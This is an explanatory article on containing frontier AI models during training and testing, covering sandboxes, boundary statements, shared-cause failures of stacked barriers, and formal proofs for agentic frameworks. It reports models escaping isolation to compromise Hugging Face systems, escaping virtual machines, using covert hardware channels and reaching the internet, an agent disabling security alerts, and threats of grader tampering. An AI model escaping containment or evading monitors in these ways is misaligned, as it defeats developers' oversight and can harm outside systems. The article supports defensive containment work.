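# Containing frontier AI systems, and how far this limits the speed of development

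## What containment is and how it can hold up a training run

Containment, in AI development, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system tries to do. Computer security has an older form of containment, in which engineers run untrusted programs in isolated parts of a machine so that a hostile program can damage only the part it runs in. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, now train and test those models behind barriers of the same kind. In 2026, several training runs stopped or waited because the barriers had failed or were not ready.

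### From pretraining to release

Training a frontier model begins with *pretraining*, in which software adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of documents. The model has no tools at this stage. Its only effect is to produce predictions, which the software compares with the real text.

This changes with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by practising tasks and being scored on them. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command, and a computer in the developer's data centre executes it. The model receives the output and writes the next command, a cycle that can continue for hundreds of steps. A grading program then scores the result, and training software adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. A period of such practice is an *RL run*. A model that acts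 through tools over many steps is an *agent*.

A model acts on real computers long before any customer sees it, because the code it writes has to run somewhere. Even if the exercise is artificial, the computer is real and shares a network with storage, login systems and other teams' work. A command that reaches any of these has the same effect as if an employee had typed it. A model without tools can still have effects through the software that reads its output. The isolation rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore apply both to machines that run model-written code and to software that an attacker could compromise by having it process what a model wrote.

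Testing also starts early. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes evaluations throughout training and deployment, rather than a single examination before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One element it lists is an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. For an ability such as breaking into computers, that can mean testing the model with some of its safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing models this way in July 2026 when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

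OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, groups training and testing together as research, followed by internal deployment and then external deployment. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for their work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, employees may let a model reach the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. External deployment, or release to the public, brings far more users, some of them ill-intentioned, but by then the model may already have had more access to its developer's systems than any customer will give it to theirs.

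### The basic terms

*Containment* limits what an AI system can access. It works like giving a new bank clerk a key that opens one till but not the vault, a limit that holds whether the clerk is honest, careless or a thief. In a developer's research cluster, the equivalent might be a machine with no network route to the internet. Each technical layer of this kind is a *barrier*. A typical barrier is a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running code.

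The clerk also has written instructions to pay customers who show identification, from one till and up to a stated sum. Anything not in the instructions is forbidden. An AI system's *operating boundary* is likewise a written list of the effects the system may have, with everything else forbidden. Barriers enforce the list but cannot replace it, because even a perfectly solid barrier is useless in the wrong place. Any effect outside the list is a *breach*, even if it is harmless, as when the clerk opens a colleague's till to put money in.

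*Alignment* is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend. In the bank example, it is the clerk's honesty and some grasp of what the bank wants, because a well-meaning clerk who misreads an instruction can also do damage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it thought the instruction applied to the alerts as well.

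*Monitoring* means watching a model's actions, and where possible its reasoning, to notice a breach. It doesn't stop a breach by itself, so it helps only if someone checks the results while there is still time to act.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models when *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 criteria. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

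The Critical rule matters most for decisions about a training run, because under it unfinished safeguards can block training as well as launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it later required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving that model.

### Whether containment must come before alignment

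Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in a post on X on 7 January 2026 that the industry is wrong to put alignment before containment. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* reports that he defined containment as the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints, and alignment as ensuring that the system reflects human values and acts in humanity's interest. He said that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely", and complained that people mention containment and alignment together but push ahead with alignment while containment remains unsolved.

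The 2026 post uses "containment" in a narrower, more technical sense than Suleyman once did. In Marketplace's *It’s imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), an interview about one of his books, the word meant the ability to slow or even stop any technology at any point in its development or deployment. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, an Italian report from September 2026, containment in the newer sense means giving AI systems less autonomy, deliberately choosing which tools they may use, and keeping them within the environment their developers had in mind.

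There is a decent argument behind the post, although the post itself is closer to a slogan than a proof. Its steering metaphor also doesn't quite work, because a driver steers with the wheel, and the crash barrier is there for when steering fails. The argument is that developers cannot put a model into every situation it might meet, so they cannot fully establish how far to trust it. OpenAI, which invests heavily in alignment, acknowledges this. Its researchers rely on tests in more limited settings, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it does in real work.

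A barrier can work even when developers don't know what a model intends. For example, a model running on a machine with no route to the internet can't reach it, whatever the model intends. Every developer is currently unsure about alignment, and so has good reason to want the barrier in place before the model acts. Suleyman (2025) adds in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that if a system could keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it constantly.

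The opposing view starts from the weaknesses of barriers, which consist of software and settings. People make mistakes in both, and frontier models have become good at finding them. In the 2010s, Nick Bostrom and other philosophers who wrote about hypothetical superintelligent machines already treated confinement as a supplement to alignment for roughly this reason. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to a similar conclusion about real systems, that a developer should not rely on sandboxing alone.

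The other difficulty, which may be harder to solve, is that models need access to do useful work. A coding agent that cannot touch the company's code is well contained, but it cannot do its job. Better engineering can fix a flaw in a sandbox but cannot remove this trade-off, which explains a shift that IT之家 reports in OpenAI's approach. Once a model enters internal use, the company relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and watches in particular for attempts to get round restrictions or send data where it should not go.

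The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Suleyman wants alignment as well as containment, and OpenAI's account of the research stage puts sandboxed environments first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, also warns that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, which is consistent with Suleyman's position. The two camps still disagree about how much containment can do once a model has been deployed on real work.

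Suleyman's order looks right for an RL run. Training keeps changing the model, so evidence of good behaviour from last week is about a slightly different model. Developers can also deny a model access more easily during training than when staff use it internally, and OpenAI has decided that its frontier training environments will not have live internet access. A model used internally needs access to do much of its work, so the case for relying mainly on barriers is considerably weaker there, and the developer needs stronger evidence about the model itself.

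### How containment turns into delay

Some of the delay comes before a run begins. Engineers have to write down the boundary, then build and test the barriers, and no model can practise tasks on the machines until they are ready. After the July incident, OpenAI halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still idle, waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments.

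Safety paperwork falls into the same period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the requirement applies to continuing a run, it is stricter than a single permit at the start.

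Containment can also slow a run once it is under way. Isolation rules out some convenient ways of working. Without the live internet, for instance, someone presumably has to build an imitation web for tasks that involve the web. Monitoring also uses chips. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is running a model to get its output, as opposed to changing it), but said the share varies a great deal between workloads. With a fixed stock of chips, a run that consisted entirely of monitored inference would take about 20% longer, and one in which monitored inference made up half the computing would take about 10% longer. A developer with spare chips could avoid this delay by spending more money on computing.

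A run may also have to stop midway if a check fails, either because a barrier has given way or because the model has behaved in a way nobody can explain. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even a false alarm can therefore delay a run if the teams cannot disprove it in time. OpenAI may also modify or pause a run if signs of misalignment build up during training. Some stops may be long, because the policies that METR compared include commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards for them exist.

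A little arithmetic shows how these costs combine. Let *B* be the time until the boundary is ready, *P* the time until everything else is ready (chips, data, practice tasks), *L* the length of the run without safeguards, *s* the fraction by which safeguards slow it, and *D* the time lost to stops. Then

$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\ B - P) + sL + D$$

People tend to misjudge how much building barriers delays a training run. It delays the start only if it takes longer than the run's other preparations, so the same engineering can hold up one run and not another. If the chips and practice tasks take eight weeks to get ready, barriers that take six weeks to build alongside them add no delay, though they still require money and effort. Barriers that take ten weeks delay the start by two. If the run would otherwise last ten weeks and safeguards slow it by a tenth, that adds another week, plus the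 length of any stops.

Delaying a training run also does not necessarily delay capabilities by the same amount. While OpenAI's largest planned RL run was on hold in August, the company continued with smaller training runs and evaluations, and some of what it learned from them may have saved time later. Containment was one reason for the hold, but OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It is therefore hard to tell from a public announcement of a pause how much time the containment barriers themselves took.

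Does containment limit how fast developers scale capabilities, or does the pace depend on chips, data and money, with containment mattering only after something has gone wrong? How can a developer show that a boundary holds against a model that is good at finding software flaws? Since no proof or test will cover everything, what evidence is enough to start a training run?

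## Setting the boundary and building the barriers

Before engineers build a barrier, someone has to decide what it must hold in. For an RL run, the operating boundary records that decision. It bans all unlisted effects in one line, but it takes much longer to list the *channels*, which are any routes by which the model's actions could affect something outside. Engineers can only block the channels they have thought of.

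### Hidden channels and people

Butler Lampson, an American computer scientist, described the difficulty in 1973 in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants it to do its job without leaking the data to the program's owner. Closing the obvious routes, such as files and messages, isn't enough. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program could encode some of the data in the amount. It could also alternate between heavy computing and near-idleness, which a second program on the same machine could detect as changes in its own speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a *covert channel*, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all.

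His simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other. Few useful programs could work that way, so he also allowed a confined program to call others, provided that each was either trustworthy or confined too. A research cluster has the same structure, since a model gets software from a package server, which gets files from a storage system. A weakness in either the server or the storage system is also a weakness in the model's confinement.

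A later debate about hypothetical superintelligent machines added people to the list of channels. Its participants imagined an *AI box*, an isolated computer whose only output is text for a human operator. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that such a box would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers could, over years of its own time, come up with helpful advice that happened to set it free. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, tried this out by playing the AI in text chats with volunteers playing the gatekeeper, and reported that the first two let him out.

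This evidence is weak because there were only a few games, all between humans, and Yudkowsky has kept the transcripts private. But a model's effects can cross the boundary through people without superhuman persuasion. If an engineer copies a script that a model wrote and runs it outside the sandbox, the script's effects have crossed the boundary, whether the model talked the engineer into it or the engineer was in a hurry.

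### From a list of channels to a claim

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a format for writing all this down. The three researchers, who work at Fujitsu, use "sandbox" more broadly than most engineers do. They mean the whole controlled experiment around an AI system, with its monitoring, its stop controls and its records. They describe it by eight parts:

$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$$

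*U* is the system under test, *E* its environment and *B* the boundary. *C* covers the inputs the experimenters can vary, *M* the monitoring and *I* the means of intervening. *A* is the preserved record of what happened. *R* is the residual risk, or what could still get across the boundary despite the controls. *R* should have its own entry because a team in a hurry will be tempted to leave it out.

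The framework sorts sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins (models linked to a real machine or process), security test ranges, supervised regulatory trials, and environments for agents. An RL run on coding tasks belongs to the last type. Agent environments typically go wrong when designers leave out the consequences an action would have for real accounts, privacy or security. If the model is also good at breaking into computers, the run needs the features of a security test range as well. The most common mistake with those ranges is to assume too weak an attacker. Singh and colleagues warn that combining two types can open a new route across the boundary at the point where they join.

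The eight parts matter because they limit what a developer may claim. A claim in this framework says that a system showed some property in a stated sandbox, over the scenarios that the team really ran, under stated assumptions. Those assumptions fall under six headings:

- fidelity: how closely the environment resembles the real thing
- coverage: which events and attackers the team tried
- observability: what the monitors cannot see
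- containment: how much harm is possible during the run itself
- transfer: why the result should hold in another setting
- governance: who reviews the record, and how it enters the decision

Reviewers then grade the evidence on each dimension that the claim needs as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. If *e*(*d*) is the grade for dimension *d*, and Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions without which claim *D* would collapse, the claim can earn no more than

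$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

In one of the paper's examples, an agent does well on simulated websites and apps, and its developer wants to claim that it is safe with people's real accounts. The records may be excellent and the results repeatable, but nobody has shown that the permission controls work on a real account. The grade for the whole claim is therefore Absent, and more successful simulated tasks would not raise it.

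When someone is deciding whether a run may start, the rule allows a Strong grade for containment only if both the boundary and a way to intervene have been tested. A barrier that exists only in a design document, however good, gets Moderate at best. The rule limits how high a grade can be but doesn't give a probability of safety, so a claim with Strong grades throughout could still be false. The grades also depend on judgement, and most of the paper's worked cases concern cars, robots and water plants rather than language models in a data centre.

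### A boundary statement for an invented run

Suppose a developer wants a model to practise repairing faulty programs. The run and its numbers are invented. A statement for it could fit on one page.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| System under test | One unreleased model, with the software that passes its commands to a machine and returns the output. Later versions from the same run count as the same system until a test places one above the next capability threshold. |
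| Environment | 20,000 repair tasks. Each attempt gets a new virtual machine containing one code repository and its tests, with no real user data. An attempt ends after two hours. |
| Permitted effects | Read and change files in its own machine. Run programs there. Fetch software from the package store. Submit one patch for grading. |
| Forbidden effects | Everything else, including contact with another attempt, use of any credential, and changes to the grader, the logs or the training software. |
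| Network | No route to the internet, even to look up a site's address. Two internal connections: the package store (read only) and the grader (submit only). |
| Shared services | Package store, grader, log collector, scheduler, training software. Each treats anything from the model as hostile. None holds a credential that works outside this run. |
| Stored files | Only the patch, the score and the transcript leave the machine. The scheduler erases the rest. Transcripts go to storage that nobody can overwrite. |
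| Shared hardware | Attempts share processors and might signal to each other through timing. The team accepts this as residual risk because neither attempt has a route out. |
| Human operators | Researchers may read transcripts and patches. Nobody runs model-written code outside a virtual machine or widens access because a transcript suggests it. |
| Assumptions | The list of shared services is complete. The virtual machines withstand a model with this level of hacking ability. Alarms reach someone who can stop the run. |
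| Expiry | The statement lapses when anyone adds a tool, a service or a connection. Two people must approve its replacement. |

Engineers can test most of these lines by trying to break them. For example, they can try to look up a web address from inside the machine, but there is no such direct test for "the model operates safely".

The network entry is deliberately strict. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a report on the technology site Lowyat.NET, quotes OpenAI's condition that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". Because of the word "arbitrary", a model that reached one outside service in a limited way might not violate that condition, but it would breach the statement above.

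Each line also needs a matching threat. Singh and colleagues describe a threat by its actor, its path and the boundary that path crosses, its target, its impact, and the control against it, along with the evidence for that control and the risk that remains. For the patch that the model submits, the actor is a model that has learned to seek high scores and is good at finding software flaws. The path is the patch itself, which crosses from the virtual machine into the grader. The target is the grading program, and the impact is a false score. The control might be to open every patch in a separate virtual machine. The evidence would come from engineers attacking that setup with hostile patches beforehand, and the remaining risk is whatever they failed to find.

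Such a breach would harm nothing outside the company, at least at first. But the training software would reward the tampering, and the record would show the task as solved. The framework counts corrupted evidence as a failure in its own right, alongside outward harm. In an RL run, it may be the more insidious of the two, because the people deciding whether to continue rely on the same record.

### The barriers, from the inside out

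Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, advises developers to treat a model as already compromised. Security engineers have long designed networks as if an intruder were already inside, and this approach suits AI containment because it doesn't rely on the model having good intentions. The advice is easier to follow in a training run than in internal use, where models need wider access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

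According to IT之家, OpenAI said in November that its rebuilt research systems use several layers of isolation: sandboxes with restricted privileges, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. It also said that frontier training has no live internet access.

The first barrier is restricted privileges, which means the operating system lets a program in the sandbox open only certain files and use only certain functions. This prevents ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting another team's work, and limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password. OpenAI said in August that it had reduced *standing privileges*, the permissions an account holds all the time rather than for one job, and had removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

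Those services matter because a program with broad permissions may act on behalf of a model that has few. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s new platform looks to stop AI agents breaking out of control* (2026), the agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident took over an internal tool for installing software before they reached the internet. But an agent that cannot install software cannot practise much of what programmers do. Someone therefore has to stock a package store and keep it up to date, and researchers who once had wide access have to request that access.

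A virtual machine protects against a model that defeats those permissions. A *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, imitates a whole computer, so an agent that gains complete control of its operating system controls only the imitation. The hypervisor and the physical chips remain exposed to attack. When OpenAI set its own models to attack its research environments, they found ways out of virtual machines and ways for agents in separate tasks to communicate through shared hardware, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The hardware route is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. It doesn't lead to the internet by itself, but two agents could use it to share what they discover, so developers couldn't assume that their attempts are separate. Virtual machines also use extra memory and computing time, and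 a large run may need thousands at once.

The network perimeter around the machines is a set of rules about which computers may communicate. A cloud perimeter applies similar rules to the accounts that control a data centre, where the wrong credential could be used to open stored files or start new machines. OpenAI said in August that it had designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

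Every working perimeter, however, still needs some connections to the outside. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the connections out of its training systems but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services and gained limited forms of internet access. The company's statement in ETV Bharat sounds more reassuring. It says that the agents found no route that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Both accounts can be true, but the second does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and it relies heavily on the monitors working.

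OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network rules. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, it still considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. Some of the equipment used to monitor a model could therefore also give it a way out. A one-way data link would work for logs, but not for logins, which need a reply.

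Perimeters can also fail because they are misconfigured. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns site names into network addresses. In August, the company had described a design meant to withstand single compromises, but it had only begun to put the stronger requirements in place, so the incident may reflect unfinished work rather than a bad design. The distinction matters little to the person approving a run, because only the barriers already in place can contain the model.

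### Training without the live internet

The model got out of what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large indexed store of saved web pages in which agents can learn to search, browse and use applications. The agents keep their browsers and coding tools, but may communicate only with approved agents. This makes the boundary much easier to enforce, because any connection from a training task to the internet is a breach. If tasks could use the web, engineers would have to tell acceptable connections from unacceptable ones, which is hard when a harmful request can look like an ordinary one.

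The offline world still has weaknesses. The store of saved pages is a service that every agent uses, and OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, as The Indian Express reports them, recommend attacking all such services in tests and give an internet cache as the example. Saved pages can also contain hostile text, such as instructions planted for AI agents to follow. Removing internet access also does not protect the developer's own network.

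How much a model loses by training on saved pages instead of the live web depends on the task. Saved pages are fine for learning to find a fact in a long document, but much less useful for learning to deal with a site that changes its answer each time, asks for a login or rejects a form for an obscure reason. ETV Bharat reports OpenAI's view that training and most testing do not need the internet. That is believable for coding and mathematics but harder to accept for agents whose job will be to browse, and "most testing" implies that some tests do need it. In the terms of *AI Sandboxes*, the weak points are fidelity and transfer, because success on saved pages is little evidence of how a model will behave on live ones. Training offline may only delay the model's first encounter with the real web until it is more capable.

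A stricter option is an *air gap*, which disconnects the data centre itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the added security would be worth it. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, he was thinking of a company that took this step alone. His objection is strong against an air gap but much weaker against the offline world, because researchers can still reach that world from their desks.

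The way researchers work is part of the difficulty, though. In September, according to InfoCom, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training draws on many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. A boundary statement that lapses with every new connection would therefore lapse very often. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer nonetheless considered sandboxing a tractable problem. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie, so OpenAI is not alone in accepting some of the drawbacks of isolation.

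### Barriers that fail together

Developers stack barriers because they expect each to fail sometimes. If two barriers each fail once in 100 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases.

Now let a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both at once, and call that fraction *β*. The other nine tenths remain independent. The probability that both barriers fail becomes

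$$P = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

which is about eleven times worse. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third barrier with the same weakness would only bring the figure down from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving the shared fraction, without adding any barrier, would bring it down to about 0.0006. A developer with a month of engineering time may therefore do better to separate two existing barriers than to build another.

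The numbers are illustrative, and a capable model makes them harder to interpret. Failures in this calculation occur by chance, but a model may search for a weakness. An exploit that works once will tend to work on every machine with the same software until someone fixes the flaw. It is therefore safer to read 0.0011 as the chance that a particular set-up is unsound than as a failure rate per task, which would suggest that most tasks in an unsound set-up are safe.

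Shared causes of failure are easy to find in real systems. TechCentral.ie lists gVisor, Kata Containers and the Linux kernel among the open-source projects to which OpenAI contributed security patches after its tests. The first two isolate programs in different ways, but both normally run on Linux, so a team that used one inside the other would still have a single kernel underneath. Two barriers may also share a login service, or a flaw caused by one engineer's misunderstanding. Singh and colleagues point out that controls which depend on the same compromised sensor, clock or source of authority can fail together.

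Nvidia has tried to reduce this dependence with separate hardware. Its Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September 2026, has two main parts. OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes and applies rules about files, processes, network connections and credentials. Sentry monitors the agents' traffic from a separate networking processor and can cut an agent off within milliseconds. An agent that took over the main processor would not automatically control the one monitoring it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes these as barriers outside the model's application layer. They fit Nadella's advice because they don't rely on the model's cooperation.

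Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026) reports Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano's claim that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face incident if OpenAI had used it in early model evaluations. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the seller, and nobody can rerun the incident with the platform in place. The platform is a reference design that partners turn into products, so its strength will depend on how they build and configure it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that AI safety is an infrastructure problem for better engineering to solve. Separate hardware supports part of that argument, but the operator still has to specify what both OpenShell and Sentry allow. If the boundary statement omits a service or permits too much, both may let the same breach through even when working as designed.

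## Proving that the enforcing software is correct

A well-placed barrier can still fail because its software contains a mistake. Testing finds some mistakes, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may find others. *Formal verification* is meant to rule out mistakes with a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

### What a proof covers

Suppose a program has to turn any number into one between 0 and 1. Its *specification*, an exact description of what it must do, could be that the result is never below 0 or above 1. The *implementation*, which is the program itself, returns 0 for anything below 0, 1 for anything above 1, and any other number unchanged. The *proof* that the implementation meets the specification needs only these three cases to cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test suite covers only the numbers someone put in it.

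A program that always returns 0 also meets this specification, and the proof would be valid, because the specification does not require numbers already in range to stay the same. The specification is therefore part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that a proof assumes to be right. The trusted base also includes the program that checks the proof, the chip, and usually the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip.

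The best-known example of a full proof is the one for seL4, an operating-system *kernel*, the core program that controls which memory and devices other programs may use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. It assumed, among other things, that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, so a similar proof for all of it would take far more work.

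A more practical approach is to move the critical work into a small component and verify only that. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did this with a component that keeps virtual machines apart. Mulligan (2025) announced it to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. According to *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI, the engineers designed it for proof from the start. They verified that it behaves as specified and isolates the machines. AWS made it generally available in June 2026 on all machines with its Graviton5 chip. Such a proof targets escapes from virtual machines, like those in OpenAI's attacks on its own systems.

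Machine-checked proofs can leave parts of a system unverified. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the stored memory of AI agents, includes machine-checked proofs of its central guarantees, but several results about whole runs have only ordinary written proofs. The machine-checked proofs also don't show that the mathematical model matches the deployed software.

### A model that might do anything

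*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal verification to an *agentic framework*, the software that carries out the actions described in a model's output. The proof treats the model as an *oracle*, a source of values with unknown workings, and proves nothing about the model itself. It has to hold for any value the model outputs, an assumption verification researchers call *havoc*. This is roughly the mathematical version of Nadella's advice to treat a model as already compromised.

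The only restriction on the oracle is that every output must be an action of a stated type. A *typed action interface* lists the kinds of action available and the details each kind takes, like a form with fixed boxes. The framework responds to an action with a *boundary event*, which is an effect on something outside the framework. If it rejects the action, it records an event with no effect.

In a simplified version of the program-repair run, the model can do only three things. *W* is the list of files in the task. The allow-list *L* contains two software packages, pytest and numpy. The framework keeps a count *n* of submitted patches, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each submission.

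| Action | Check | Event if the check passes | Event if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read(file) | The file is in *W* | FileRead(file) | No effect |
| Fetch(package) | The package is in *L* | PackageRequested(package) | No effect |
| Submit(patch) | *n* = 0 | PatchSubmitted(patch) | No effect |

If the model outputs Fetch(numpy), Fetch(scanner), Submit(A) and Submit(B), in that order, the framework requests numpy, ignores the second action, submits A and ignores B.

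The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on a single step, where *s* is the state before the step, *a* the action, *e* the event and *s*′ the state afterwards. In this example it requires that

$$e = \text{FileRead}(f) \Rightarrow f \in W$$

$$e = \text{PackageRequested}(p) \Rightarrow p \in L$$

$$e = \text{PatchSubmitted}(q) \Rightarrow n = 0$$

The proof has six cases, because each of the three kinds of action either passes or fails its check. A single case covers the infinitely many possible package names that are not on the list. The proof also holds for a more capable model, because that model can only choose among the same actions.

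### From the design to the program

The six cases concern a design. A real program stores its data differently and has more ways to go wrong, so Moon and Varshney also prove that the program *refines* the design, meaning that everything the program does matches something the design could have done. In the formulas, *M* marks the design and *I* marks the program (the implementation). The relation ℛ pairs each state of the design with the program states that mean the same thing, and 𝒬 does the same for events.

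Under the first condition, R1, the design and the program start in matching states:

$$(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$$

R2 covers each later step. If the two are in matching states and the program takes a step, the design must be able to take a step with the same action and a matching event, and end in a matching state:

$$s_I \xrightarrow[a]{e_I} s_I' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s_M', e_M:\; s_M \xrightarrow[a]{e_M} s_M',\;\; (s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R},\;\; (e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$$

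R3 carries safety across. Let *t* stand for a whole step: the state before it, the action, the event and the state afterwards. If the design's step satisfies the design's policy, the matching step of the program must satisfy the program's policy:

$$\Pi_M(t_M) \Rightarrow \Pi_I(t_I)$$

Trying to prove R2 exposes most mistakes. Suppose the program resets its patch counter to 0 after a network error, so that the model could submit a second patch. The design has no step that lowers *n*, so nothing in it matches the reset, and the proof fails. A tester would find the same mistake only by submitting another patch after a network error.

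The *soundness theorem* has two premises. One is that every step of the design satisfies its policy for any sequence of actions, and the other is that the program refines the design. It follows that in every run, with any oracle whatever,

$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \quad \text{for every step } i \geq 0$$

In words, no sequence of actions can make the program produce an event that its policy forbids. For any run of the program, R1 gives a matching start in the design, and R2 gives a matching design step for each program step, with the same actions. By the first premise, all the design's steps are safe, so by R3, the program's steps are safe too.

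Refinement is an old technique, but Moon and Varshney knew of no earlier use of this kind of proof on an agentic framework. The theorem concerns only safety, so a framework that ignored every action would also satisfy it.

### What the PocketFlow proof took

Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. They verified the loop that handles the model's actions, using an interface with four types of action. The policy restricts file reads to a set folder and tool calls to an allow-list, and it limits the number of steps. They wrote the code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then compiled it into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

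Language models did much of the kind of work that had taken seL4's developers years. In an automated seven-stage process, two Claude models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny checked them. Moon and Varshney ran the process four times on two small workflows, and Dafny verified every path through them, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. These figures leave out the human work of designing the process. PocketFlow is also tiny, even compared with seL4, so the results are weak evidence about how much work a proof for a full-sized framework would take.

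A model can write a safety proof without much risk, because Dafny rejects invalid proofs. The specification is a bigger worry, since a model that can see the code may describe what the code already does and call it a safety rule. Moon and Varshney therefore had the model write the safety property without access to the code. They also checked automatically that a gutted version of the proof and a version with a deliberate mistake both failed.

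These precautions did not catch everything. One of the workflows retrieves documents, but the template for the safety rules had an entry only for tool calls. When Moon and Varshney let the model see the code, for comparison, it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the allow-list was then true only because there were no tool calls. All the automatic checks passed, even though nothing in the proof restricted which documents the agent could open. Without access to the code, the model had treated documents as tool calls, so the rule it proved did restrict them. Whoever approves a run therefore needs someone to read the specification, even when the proof has passed.

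A rule can also be meaningful but slightly wrong. PocketFlow's file rule requires the text of every path that the framework records to begin with the folder's name. Such a path can still lead outside the folder, for instance through a link inside it, unless other code resolves such links first. The proof would still be valid even though the agent would be reading a file outside the folder.

### A permitted service with its own connection

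In the example with three actions, Fetch(numpy) is permitted. If the package store has no copy of numpy and downloads one from the public internet, the model's action has caused traffic outside the boundary. The policy holds and the theorem is still true, because the framework produced the event PackageRequested(numpy) and numpy is on the allow-list. The store made the outside connection itself, and the proof contains no event for it.

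The model could hardly attack the store when it has only two package names to choose from. But a patch can contain anything, and the grader has to process it. If the grader has a flaw and its own outside connection, a permitted patch might give the model control of that connection. The part that an internal tool played in the Hugging Face incident makes this risk plausible.

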